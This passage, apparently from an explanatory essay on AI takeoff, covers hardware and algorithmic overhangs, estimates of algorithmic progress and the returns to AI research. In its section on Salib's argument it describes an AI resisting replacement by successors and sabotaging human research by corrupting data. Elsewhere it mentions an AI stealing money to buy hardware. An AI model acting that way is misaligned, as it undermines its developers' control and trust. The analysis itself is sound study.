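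A jump of this size would happen only once, but it could still matter. In the brain-based estimate, it would raise the number of human-level copies the same machines could run from 58,000 to about 390,000.

A loop is different because each gain makes the next one easier to find. Suppose every two improvements make the AI skilled enough, on average, to reach one more that was previously too hard. The first 20 then bring 10 more within reach, those 10 bring another 5, and so on, for a total of 40. The total depends heavily on how many more improvements each one brings within reach.

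| New improvements uncovered by each one | Total improvements | Total gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a stock only) | 20 | 6.7 times |
| 0.5 | 40 | 45 times |
| 0.75 | 80 | about 2,000 times |
| 0.9 | 200 | about 190 million times |

This number works like the multiplication factor in a nuclear chain reaction. If it is 1 or more, each batch of improvements is at least as large as the last, and progress continues until it reaches some physical limit. If it is below 1, the batches shrink and progress eventually stops, but the total gain may still be enormous. Nobody knows the number for AI research, although researchers have tried to estimate a related quantity, the returns to research, or *r*.

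In a complete loop, an AI designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this recursive self-improvement and says, "We are not there yet". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says weaker loops, in which people still do part of the work, are arguably already running.

### Computing power already built

Companies have built huge data centres for language models, and a better method could use the same chips immediately, without the slow scaling-up that followed the transformer. According to Astral Codex Ten, any leading laboratory willing to bet on a new paradigm could quickly give it enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain.

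According to a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1*, the 3 × 10²³ operations that may match a human lifetime of computation cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. At the 2025 price, a company with $1 billion and a method that learned as efficiently as people do could train 5,000 versions and keep the best. But if early versions needed 1,000 times as much computing power, as Greenblatt expects, each would cost $200 million and the company could train only five.

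Another reader questioned whether one lifetime of data is the right measure. Evolution shaped the brain before any of us began to learn, using far more data than one life provides, and researchers may have to repeat some of evolution's search. The commenter replied that evolution was extremely wasteful, but agreed that both measures deserve some weight.

The term "hardware overhang" often comes up in debates about pausing AI. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a hypothetical five-year ban on AI progress during which chips keep improving. When the ban ends, developers can immediately train much larger models. At one commenter's prices, the same money would buy nearly seven times as much computing power. The post looks for similar cases in other technologies and finds none. A follow-up comment gives land speed records as a partial exception, but the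 effect did not last, and few people put much effort into breaking the records. The lack of examples is fairly weak evidence about AI, because technologies rarely stop advancing while their main input gets steadily cheaper.

Even if a hardware overhang exists, developers can use it up only once. A reader in *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of a chapter in Nick Bostrom's book, calls such overhangs "one-off events" and suspects that AI has already used them up. Today's leading companies do have few idle chips, but the owner of a new method could run it on machines taken from older models. The reader also considers an AI that earns or steals money to buy more hardware. The extra hardware would transform a project run by nine people in a basement, but it would matter much less to one that already had a government's budget.

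### Knowledge nobody has used

Steven Byrnes describes a store of unused knowledge about the brain, which he calls a "neuroscience overhang". By his estimate, neuroscientists have published 100,000 papers describing the brain in "excruciating detail", but AI researchers can do little with most of them because nobody knows how the parts produce intelligence. He expects that once people broadly understand how the brain works things out, they will look up its remaining tricks whenever they get stuck and quickly add them to AI.

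Greenblatt, who expects slow progress even after the outline is clear, thinks this is possible but unlikely, especially before AI can automate AI research.

Chemistry offers some support to both. Chemists had been measuring atomic weights for decades when Dmitri Mendeleev published his periodic table in 1869. The table made sense of those measurements and let him predict several unknown elements from its gaps. But chemists found three of the best-known predicted elements only in 1875, 1879 and 1886, because someone still had to isolate each one in a laboratory. A theory of the cortex might similarly help researchers see which papers matter, but they might then find that nobody has measured what they need.

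Bostrom suggested that the text people have already written is another store of knowledge. A machine that could understand it might read the whole internet very quickly and become much more capable. Language models have already taken in much of this text during training, so most of that gain has probably happened. The remaining gain would come from knowledge that no single document contains, such as that a method in one field would solve a problem in another.

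### Unused algorithms

AI researchers publish far more ideas than anyone tests at large scale. If a developer can use or leave out each of twenty methods, there are just over a million possible combinations (2²⁰), and human teams will try very few of them. AI that could choose promising combinations and test them cheaply would find some of the improvements those teams miss. *From AGI to ASI* cites AlphaEvolve and an earlier system, FunSearch, as evidence that searches guided by language models can find algorithms and mathematical constructions that were not in the models' training data.

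Sometimes an overhang exists because companies have no reason to try the ideas they already have. Scott Alexander thinks the leading laboratories already have various proposals for new paradigms, but he expects companies to switch only when language models stop improving. After a stall, the companies would spend a few confused months trying the proposals until one worked.

Both routes still use computing power, because someone has to train a model to find out whether a method works. An AI that has a thousand good ideas a day but only enough computing power to test ten will get through its list slowly.

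### Abilities already in a model

A finished model can often do more than its users get out of it. Better instructions, extra software, access to tools and a little more training can all improve its results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) counts a year of such enhancements as equivalent to tripling the computing power used in training. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the surrounding software can matter on a single test.

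Developers can release these gains faster than any others, because they do not have to train a new model and every copy can benefit on the same day. That is why they usually look for these gains first. Each new model partly replenishes the supply, because nobody has yet learned how to use it well.

### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom summed up the speed of a takeoff in one relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

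Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system more intelligent by a given amount. Nobody has good units for either, so the relation between them is useful for organising the argument but not for predicting a date.

Progress can speed up because effort rises or because recalcitrance falls. If effort stays at 100 and recalcitrance drops from 100 to 1, the rate of progress goes from 1 to 100. The rate also goes from 1 to 100 if effort rises from 100 to 100,000 while recalcitrance rises from 100 to 1,000.

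Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low once someone finds the right paradigm, so a takeoff could be fast even if effort on AI research didn't increase. People who expect language models to lead to superintelligence usually think recalcitrance is high and rising steeply. They get a fast takeoff by assuming that effort rises even faster, because AI does a growing share of the research.

If the last step to superintelligence takes 30 person-years, the most Byrnes expects, 15 people could finish it in two years. If it takes 3 million person-years, in line with *AI 2027*, finishing in two years would take 1.5 million researchers, and only copies of an AI could supply that many.

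*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that if AI progress continues only as far as scaling allows, the research effort AI supplies could grow by a factor of 10¹¹ in a decade. Part of that growth would only bring AI's contribution up to that of human researchers. Copies of an AI also tend to duplicate one another's work when too many of them work on the same problem, so progress may not grow in proportion to effort.

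In Byrnes's scenario, self-improvement happens, but too late to make much difference. He contrasts this with the view of Yudkowsky, who has long emphasised how good AI would be at AI research because he considers human brains very inefficient and human institutions even more so. Byrnes replies that an AI with that much skill would already be as skilled in every other field, and that its further improvements would only shorten an already short period.

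His case depends on plenty of easy gains being left when the new method starts to look impressive. He expects its engineers to find "a ton of very obvious low-hanging fruit" and to test their ideas cheaply in parallel. But he also expects researchers to have made the easy gains in speed and efficiency earlier, while the method was still obscure, because nobody would run a year-long training job if a few months' work could shorten it. The remaining gains would therefore have to come from other changes, such as more artificial neurons or better ways for copies to share what they learn.

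The two routes would also look different beforehand. If rising effort drives the takeoff, people should see spending, chip production and AI's share of research climb for some time first. If a sudden fall in recalcitrance drives it, those figures could stay flat until the takeoff begins.

### Are the easy gains really there?

Companies competing for billions of dollars have strong reasons to take any easy gain they know about. In a version of this objection that Byrnes associates with Paul Christiano, developers will use scale, speed and large numbers of copies to make up for an AI's other weaknesses before it reaches human level. Those advantages would then no longer be available to raise it far above human level. This has largely happened with language models, which run in enormous numbers and have read far more than any person, yet still cannot do many ordinary jobs.

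Competition quickly removes large gains that people know how to make. It leaves the tiny ones, like the $10,000 savings above, which add up to something useful but not to a different kind of machine. It also leaves gains of any size that nobody yet has the skill to see. A dramatic overhang would therefore have to consist mainly of improvements that no human researcher has thought of or managed to make work. It is hard to estimate how many of those exist, and the success of past competition is weak evidence about them.

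The factor of 6.7 also assumes that the 20 improvements multiply. Suppose training consists of 20 equally long steps, and each improvement makes a different step run 10 per cent faster. All 20 together then make training only 1.1 times as fast. Other improvements overlap because they remove the same waste. If one method saves computing power by discarding badly written training text and another does so by learning less from that text, a developer who uses both may gain little more than from using one. Some improvements do multiply, such as a method that halves the number of operations and a chip that performs twice as many operations per second. The combined gain from a long list of unmade improvements could therefore be almost any size, and nobody can work it out by counting them.

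New methods may also need hardware and data that do not exist yet. One commenter on Byrnes's essay argues that the brain relies on a vast number of connections, many of them long-distance, and that today's chips do arithmetic quickly but are poorly suited to simulating such a network. If intelligence needs a different kind of hardware, an AI cannot get it by rewriting its software. *From AGI to ASI* says that physical work, such as manufacturing better chips, will slow self-improvement. It adds that the process may fizzle out because developers cannot expand good feedback and testing fast enough, or that the resources needed to sustain it may grow explosively.

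A shortage of chips would hold back AI systems doing research less if they could replace experiments with thinking. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data from four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily extra research labour makes up for a lack of computing power. Its main estimate is that one can easily replace the other, which would let AI systems speed up progress on existing machines. But chips may remain the bottleneck if progress depends on experiments as large as the biggest training runs. Data from four companies can't settle this, particularly since none of them had a large workforce of AI systems doing research in those years.

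### Would an AI use its overhang?

An AI that could improve itself might have reasons not to. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib starts from the standard argument that people should fear a more capable AI because its goals may differ from theirs. He points out that an AI has the same reason to fear a more capable successor. When he writes that an AI "wants" or "fears" something, he means only that it acts as if it did.

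His example is an AI that people trained to make paper clips, but which learned to value bending metal into the right shape. This AI builds a stronger successor and trains it to make paper clips too. The successor discovers that casting the metal is more efficient, and learns to value casting. People who want paper clips would be pleased, but for the first AI the successor is a disaster that will compete with it for metal. It would be just as dangerous for the first AI to retrain itself, since the AI that emerged might no longer care about bending.

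Copying the original goal exactly might prevent this, but neither people nor AIs know how to do that. A neural network's learned goals are spread across billions of parameters, and nobody can reliably read them out.

Salib's prediction depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities: seeing this risk, improving itself, and making sure that a successor keeps its goals. He thinks they will come in that order, from easiest to hardest. Most people can understand why a more capable AI might be dangerous, few can improve the best AI, and nobody can guarantee its goals. An AI of roughly human ability would therefore work on the last problem before improving itself. Salib expects progress to level off for a while at about human level, at least if the AIs have any influence over it. He even suggests they might sabotage human attempts to build something better, for example by corrupting researchers'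 data.

Critics reply that many improvements carry little or no risk to an AI's goals, such as running on faster processors, using better tools or making temporary copies that it deletes after each task. Salib accepts that an AI improving its own hardware would be "relatively limited and low-risk", but notes that it might have to build a chip factory, which people could notice and stop. He sees more risk in copies. If an AI's goal is to maximise the amount of metal it personally bends, each copy would aim to maximise its own amount and so become a rival.

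His argument therefore applies to some kinds of overhang much more than others. An AI could use idle chips and better tools without changing what it pursues, but a new learning algorithm could change its goals. The AI might still accept a new algorithm if it could prove the change safe. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described such a program, the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the new version will serve its goal better. But as *From AGI to ASI* notes, such a machine needs complete knowledge of itself, and Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what it can prove. An AI that required proof would probably miss many useful improvements.

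A less careful AI might take the risk, as people do, especially if it expected its developer to replace it soon anyway. Developers can also make the improvements themselves, with or without AI tools that have no goals of their own. Salib does not claim that an AI's reluctance would stop them. Anthropic already delegates a growing share of its AI development to AI systems and decides what those systems work on.

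## How many easy gains are left?

AI can improve quickly after a breakthrough only if many easy improvements remain. We can't count improvements that haven't been found, but we can look at how quickly AI methods have improved so far and where the improvements came from. If most of the progress came from thousands of small changes, a tireless AI researcher could probably find thousands more. The remaining small changes may help much less than people assume if most of the progress came from a few big ideas instead.

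### How researchers measure progress

Researchers usually measure progress in methods by the computing power it saves. Suppose last year's methods needed 100 units of compute to train a model to a certain standard, and this year's need only 25. The methods are then four times as efficient, and a developer who still uses 100 units gets a model that would have needed 400 a year ago. People call the 400 units "effective compute".

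Many forecasts rely on an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. They started from a known formula for *L*, the average penalty a model receives when it predicts the next token:

*L* = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*ᵅ + *B* ÷ *D*ᵝ

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens in the training text, and the other letters are constants. A larger network shrinks the second term and more text shrinks the third, but neither can bring the penalty below *E*. The team assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra text, and that this effect grows by a fixed percentage every year. They then found the percentages that best fitted the data. On their central estimate, the compute needed to reach a given penalty halved every 8.4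 months, so efficiency grew 2.7-fold a year, which most people round to three.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead. They placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, the same approach that underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, and assumed that

ability = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*

where *k* is how much extra compute helps and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they looked at Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes of each generation in the same way. The average was 0.168. Among the best models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply it by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. But the answer depends heavily on *k*. The first two generations of Llama give gains of four or five times a year and a later one gives 20, and the full range of uncertainty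 runs from 1 to 50.

The highest estimate comes from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute anyone had used to reach each of several scores on a common index. That minimum fell 16-fold a year at the median score and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average.

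| Estimate | Models released | Standard the models had to reach | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Equally good text prediction | about 3 times |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | to 2025 | Equal ability across 38 tests | about 6 times (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Equal score on one index, at the lowest compute so far | 16 to 60 times |

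Anson Ho, who led the first two studies, now guesses that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that it's between twofold and fiftyfold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". His 2024 study assumed that every company had equally good methods at any given time, which is false, and he cites a critic who argues that correcting this could make estimated progress as much as nine times slower.

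### Why the estimates differ

MIRI measured how quickly followers catch up, and followers can train a new model on an existing model's answers, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early small model that kept 97 per cent of a larger one's abilities for 3 per cent of the compute. Researchers usually count only the compute used to train the small model, so distillation looks like an enormous gain in efficiency. An AI trying to surpass every existing model would have no better model to copy. Catch-up rates are therefore a good guide to how soon rivals would match a breakthrough, but not to how fast the leader could improve after it.

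The catch-up figures are also unstable, with a yearly gain of about 2× at one score and nearly 30,000× at another. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that two unusually inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, had produced the result. The author removed both and still got 16× at the median and 44× on the weighted average. The critic accepted this and predicted that the compute needed to match one recent model would fall about thirteenfold in the following year.

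Another reason for the gap is that studies measure performance differently. The 2024 study looked only at text prediction, so it missed gains from the later training that teaches models to reason. Epoch AI reports that this training was worth roughly a factor of ten on some science and mathematics tests. Test scores include such gains, but they also rise when developers train specifically for the tests.

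Much of the progress came from better training text rather than better algorithms. OpenAI trained GPT-2 mostly on about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and liked. By 2025 developers could choose from far more of the web and use a second model to predict which pages would help. Patel and Han (2026) found in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that such changes in data explain most of the improvement in the text-prediction stage of training between 2019 and 2024, though they warn against concluding that work on the models mattered much less. Beren Millidge makes a similar case in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*.

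An AI could filter and write training text too, so some of these gains could be part of an overhang. Others cost money and take time, because companies have to pay experts to write good examples. Surge AI, which supplies such data, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025.

### Two changes did most of the work

A yearly rate does not show whether the gains came from many changes or only a few. Over the 11 years that the 2024 study covered, its estimate amounts to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested old and new methods side by side to try to find out which inventions produced that gain.

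They began with ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or replace one component of a system and measure how much worse it gets. They took a small modern transformer and swapped in older versions of its parts, such as the method for representing word order. Most of the newer parts each saved less than half the compute.

The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from older word-by-word networks to the transformer, gives a total of 21.7 times. When the team made all the changes together, the gain was only 7.9 times. If the 20 improvements of 10 per cent in the earlier example of an overhang overlapped to the same degree, they would make AI about 3.6 times as efficient instead of 6.7.

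That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so the team tested whether some changes matter more as models grow. They trained transformers and older networks, called LSTMs, at a range of sizes up to about 30 million parameters. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a low standard, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending this trend to the size of a large 2023 training run gives a gap of 352 times.

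The other change that grew with scale was a correction to how developers divide compute between a larger network and more text. Under a rule published in 2020, a developer with 100 times as much compute would train a network about 29 times larger on only about 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that both should grow equally, by a factor of ten each. The two rules give nearly the same result for small models, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at the scale of 2023 models the correction was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute.

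Everything else they counted adds a factor of only 2.6. Together the three factors give a gain of about 3,360 times. The transformer and the 2022 correction account for 88 per cent of that on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural scale for gains that multiply. The remaining factor of 6.5 needed to reach 22,000 may come from better data, smaller inventions or errors in the curves.

This changes what the yearly rates mean. Suppose a new design's advantage over an old one grows tenfold in seven years only because developers train larger models. A study comparing models over those years would report progress of about 39 per cent a year, even if nobody had improved the design since its invention. The reported rate depends just as much on which older design is used for comparison. Mixture of experts, a common technique that uses only part of the network for each token, needs roughly half the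 compute of an ordinary transformer at any size. As developers train larger models of this kind, their advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays the same.

The concentration of gains suggests that single ideas can matter enormously, which supports one part of the argument about a breakthrough. It weakens another part, because it also suggests that the small improvements, which an AI could most easily find in bulk, have been worth less than a factor of ten in total. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain in efficiency is worth about 17 months of ordinary growth. Achieving that gain in a single month would be a big event, but it would not turn a system that is far from dangerous into one that could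 overwhelm humanity.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also finds that more compute contributed the most to progress in the best models. In the paper's data, the compute used to train these models rose nearly 5,000-fold, far more than the estimated gains from shared methods and company secrets. Better methods mattered more for making small models capable.

Gundlach's result needs larger experiments to confirm it. Epoch AI points out that the team extrapolated its curves by a factor of about 100,000, from runs a student could afford to ones that cost millions of dollars. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models, and takes its figures for the gains from better data from other people's work. Many small inventions that nobody has tested could well account for some of the missing factor.

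It is also unclear what scale-dependent gains imply for the next breakthrough. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says they can support an argument for or against rapid self-improvement. A new design whose advantage grows with scale could show that advantage immediately in existing data centres. But such a design can look ordinary, or even worse than its rivals, in small tests, so researchers might overlook it, and an AI that tested thousands of ideas on tiny models could discard the best one.

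DeepSeek's experience shows how much computing such changes can save once a company has the hardware to use them. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million hours on more powerful chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* says that DeepSeek's most useful innovations work best at scale.

### Byrnes on the nature of the gains

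Steven Byrnes, who expects a new paradigm to replace language models, drew on Gundlach's results in a February 2026 post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and the 2022 correction, better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or by at most about 30 or 40 per cent a year. He adds that he has never trained a language model.

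Byrnes treats the work of fitting a program to particular chips as a separate category. The first version of a program may be so wasteful that engineers can make it 20 times faster. But these gains are limited, because no program can use more than 100 per cent of a chip's capacity. When companies buy new chips or connect more of them, they must redo much of this work just to keep using the same share of capacity.

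Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small language model that Andrej Karpathy published. It matches GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 for about $43,000, but costs only $73 to train. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from fitting the program to the chips. He chose these guesses to match the total. If they are about right, the last two improvements, which an AI could make by rewriting code, together account for a factor of 12.5 over seven years.

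Commenters objected that Byrnes had left out a lot. One listed 15 techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach's team had not tested, and claimed that one of them, the training algorithm Muon, saves about half the compute by itself. After this discussion, Byrnes raised his estimate from a factor of 3–5 to a factor of 10. Another commenter argued that the training behind reasoning models also belongs in the total, because it lets a small model do what a much larger one could not. Byrnes agrees that this training is important but doesn't think a single efficiency figure can describe it.

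Byrnes cares about the history because of an older dispute over how much a new method can be improved. On one view, which he associates with Paul Christiano, people using machine learning for a task soon get close to the best results their data and hardware allow. In 2018 Christiano thought it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, software and data of 2017, could nearly match the best AI of 2017 within three years. On the other view, every method can be made hundreds or thousands of times more efficient through a huge number of improvements that take thousands of person-years to find.

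Byrnes thinks the history of language models favours the first view. If he is right, the existing paradigm doesn't have many small gains left for an AI to find. He still expects a sudden takeoff, because he thinks the same pattern would let people bring a new paradigm close to its limit with very little work. The evidence against an overhang in language models is therefore compatible with his scenario, but he admits that it offers at most weak support, since it is a single case and nobody has invented the new paradigm yet.

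### Gains that people had left unmade

Some experiments directly measure how much improvement was still available. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024, people compete to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia chips. The starting program took 45 minutes, and within about a year contestants had cut that to under three. Experts had studied this kind of model for years, so a fifteenfold gain shows that even familiar systems can contain a lot of waste.

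Some of the contestants' ideas also worked in large models. Muon became known through the speedrun, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a version of it to train Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. Other ideas work only for the speedrun's model size, training text or chips. The gains also became harder to find. A commenter on Byrnes's post shared a machine-written analysis of the records, which suggests that doubling the number of records at first cut training time by about 43 per cent, but by only about 31 per cent after the twelfth record.

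In 2025 AI was still poor at finding such gains by itself. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao et al., 2025) gave AI agents the program behind one of the contest's records and asked them to match the next one. The agents struggled even with detailed hints about what the human contestants had done. Models have improved a great deal since, so this is weak evidence about what they can do now.

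By March 2026, when Karpathy released autoresearch, agents could do some of this work unaided. In autoresearch, an agent changes the training program for a small version of nanochat, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the result improves, and tries again. Over about two days, it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Karpathy then applied those to a version with twice as many layers, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, about 11 per cent. The improvements therefore still worked in a larger model, but that model was tiny compared with the leading ones.

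Anthropic reports much larger gains on a test that it repeats with each new model. It gives Claude a program that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

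A gain of that size is impossible on a well-tuned training run. If the arithmetic stays the same, a program can become 52 times faster only if it started out using less than 2 per cent of the chips' capacity. A commenter on Byrnes's post collected figures showing that Meta used 38 to 43 per cent while training Llama 3.1 on 16,000 chips. Starting from 40 per cent, using the chips more fully could speed up training by a factor of 2.5 at most. Claude's skill at this work probably carries over to large systems, but the gain there would be much smaller.

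AlphaEvolve is better evidence of how many easy gains remain in a leading company's own systems. Google reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a way to make an important calculation in the training of its Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut the total training time by 1 per cent. Google achieved this gain on its largest models, so it doesn't need to be extrapolated from smaller ones. A saving of 1 per cent is valuable to a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, but it would take about 70 such savings to halve the cost of training.

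In these examples, the gains are largest where the fewest experts had worked, ranging from a factor of 52 in a deliberately unoptimised exercise to 1 per cent at Google. Competition between companies would produce this pattern. But Google's figure comes from a weaker AI than today's, and companies have little reason to publish their best improvements.

Anthropic has evidence of neglected work inside a leading company. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error in the company's service to a thousandth of its earlier rate. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Specialists could have made these repairs, but the work was too tedious to be worth their time. The fixes made the service more reliable but did not make the model more intelligent.

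Research results may also fail to carry over to commercial models. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem about how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent, using about $18,000 of computing, but their solution did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

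### How much room is there above current methods?

Human learning suggests that much better methods are possible. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much language. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because children also learn from what they see and touch, and Llama learned far more facts and languages than any child. But those caveats don't explain as well why a teenager can learn a new game or job from a few examples.

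Models may not have closed much of this gap. The podcaster Patel argues in *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026) that it is unclear whether AI has become much better in recent years at learning from a given amount of data. Developers seem instead to have given it far more data and better data.

The brain also seems to need less computation. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second would probably be enough to match it, given the right software. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so a brain would use about 10²² to 10²⁶ operations to learn up to that age. The training run used earlier to estimate the number of AI copies took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 5 to 50,000 times as many. If the true ratio is near 50,000, a learning method as efficient as the brain's would transform AI, but if it is near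 5, the method would save about as much compute as companies add in a year.

AI methods can have a lot of room for improvement and still be hard to improve. Physicists know from the Sun that fusing hydrogen can release enormous amounts of energy, yet they have been trying to build a fusion power station since the 1950s. Similarly, the brain shows that some method can learn from little data, but researchers may not be able to reach that method through a series of small improvements to the transformer. If they have to abandon the transformer first, the gains are still possible but depend on another breakthrough.

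*Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) describes a transformer that reuses some of its computation from the previous token when it processes the next one. A standard model of the same size needs about 38 per cent more text to do as well. But the new method uses about 25 per cent more compute on the same amount of text, so the net saving in compute is only about 10 per cent. This saving disappears if developers can use a larger standard model and more text instead. The method would be most useful to developers who had run out of data, and it closes almost none of the gap between how much data a model needs to learn and how much a child needs.

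AI can get around a shortage of data by collecting or generating more, as well as by learning better. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that limited data would slow rapid self-improvement but not stop it.

### Do ideas get harder to find?

Easy discoveries tend to come first, which leaves harder ones for later. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues measured this effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Bloom's team found similar declines in research productivity in farming and medicine.

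If AI research follows the same pattern, improvements will get harder and harder for an AI to find. Rapid hiring at AI companies may have hidden this effect so far. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that their staff has grown by about 140 per cent a year since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. At that rate, a company with 100 people would have almost 1,400 three years later. If methods improved at the same speed throughout, each researcher would be contributing less than a tenth as much as before.

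The usual reply is that progress in chips did not slow down, because the number of researchers grew as well. Each doubling also took only about 14 per cent more research effort than the one before, on average, because the 18-fold increase was spread over about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014.

AI could add researchers much faster than any industry can hire them. Suppose a field that doubles its performance every two years suddenly gets 18 times as many researchers, who do not get in each other's way and have all the equipment they need. If each doubling takes 14 per cent more effort than the last, the first takes about six weeks, and the first five take nine months instead of ten years. If the number of researchers then stayed the same, progress would gradually slow, returning to one doubling every two years after about 21 doublings.

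## Does AI research by AI speed itself up?

In the chip example, the number of researchers rises once and then stays fixed. If the researchers are AI systems, their number keeps growing, because every gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more copies, and the extra copies help find the next gain. But each gain is usually harder to find than the last, so progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

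### The returns to research

Returns to research (*r*) are the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Suppose a field has used 1,000 researcher-years since it began. If another 1,000 double its efficiency once, *r* is 1, and if they double it twice, *r* is 2.

If *r* is 0.5, total effort has to double twice for efficiency to double once. After 1,000 researcher-years of work, the field needs 3,000 more for its next doubling and 12,000 more for the one after that. In general, total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) for each doubling of efficiency, so the work needed for each doubling grows by the same factor.

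Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Whenever efficiency doubles, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who get through the work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

At *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the second takes 5.3 months and the third 4.8. The whole series takes 1 ÷ (1 − 0.89), or about nine, times as long as the first doubling, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about four and a half years. At *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last, and the total time grows without limit.

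| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | about 9,000 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | about 27 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | about 3 years |
| 2.6 | 0.65 | about 17 months |

Software efficiency cannot keep doubling forever, because even a perfect program has to do some arithmetic. By the thirtieth doubling at *r* = 1.2, software would be a billion times as efficient as at the start and each doubling would take six days, but developers need time to train and test a model before it can help design the next one. The value of *r* would also fall as researchers used up the better ideas. If the human brain is close to the limit of efficient learning, the earlier estimates of its computation leave room for between 2 and 16 doublings.

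### What *r* might be

We can roughly estimate *r* from past progress. In the chip example, performance doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings. If total effort grew about as fast as the number of researchers, *r* for chips was 21 ÷ 4.2, or about 5. That did not set off an explosion because people designed the chips, and faster chips did not produce more people.

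If research effort on AI software has grown as fast as the companies' staff, by about 140 per cent a year, it has doubled 1.26 times a year. If efficiency triples every year, it doubles 1.58 times a year, so *r* is about 1.3 (1.58 divided by 1.26). Anson Ho's more recent guess of a tenfold gain each year would make *r* about 2.6. Byrnes's upper figure of 40 per cent a year, which covers better learning algorithms alone, would make it about 0.4.

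So estimates of how fast AI methods have improved differ enough that *r* could be well below 1 or well above it. The staff figure adds to the uncertainty because it covers only the years since ChatGPT appeared and includes some people who do other work.

These estimates also assume that researchers produced all the progress, although their companies were buying more computing power every year and using some of it to test ideas. If the added computing power produced part of the progress, adding AI researchers without adding chips would achieve less than these values of *r* imply.

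### Experiments need chips

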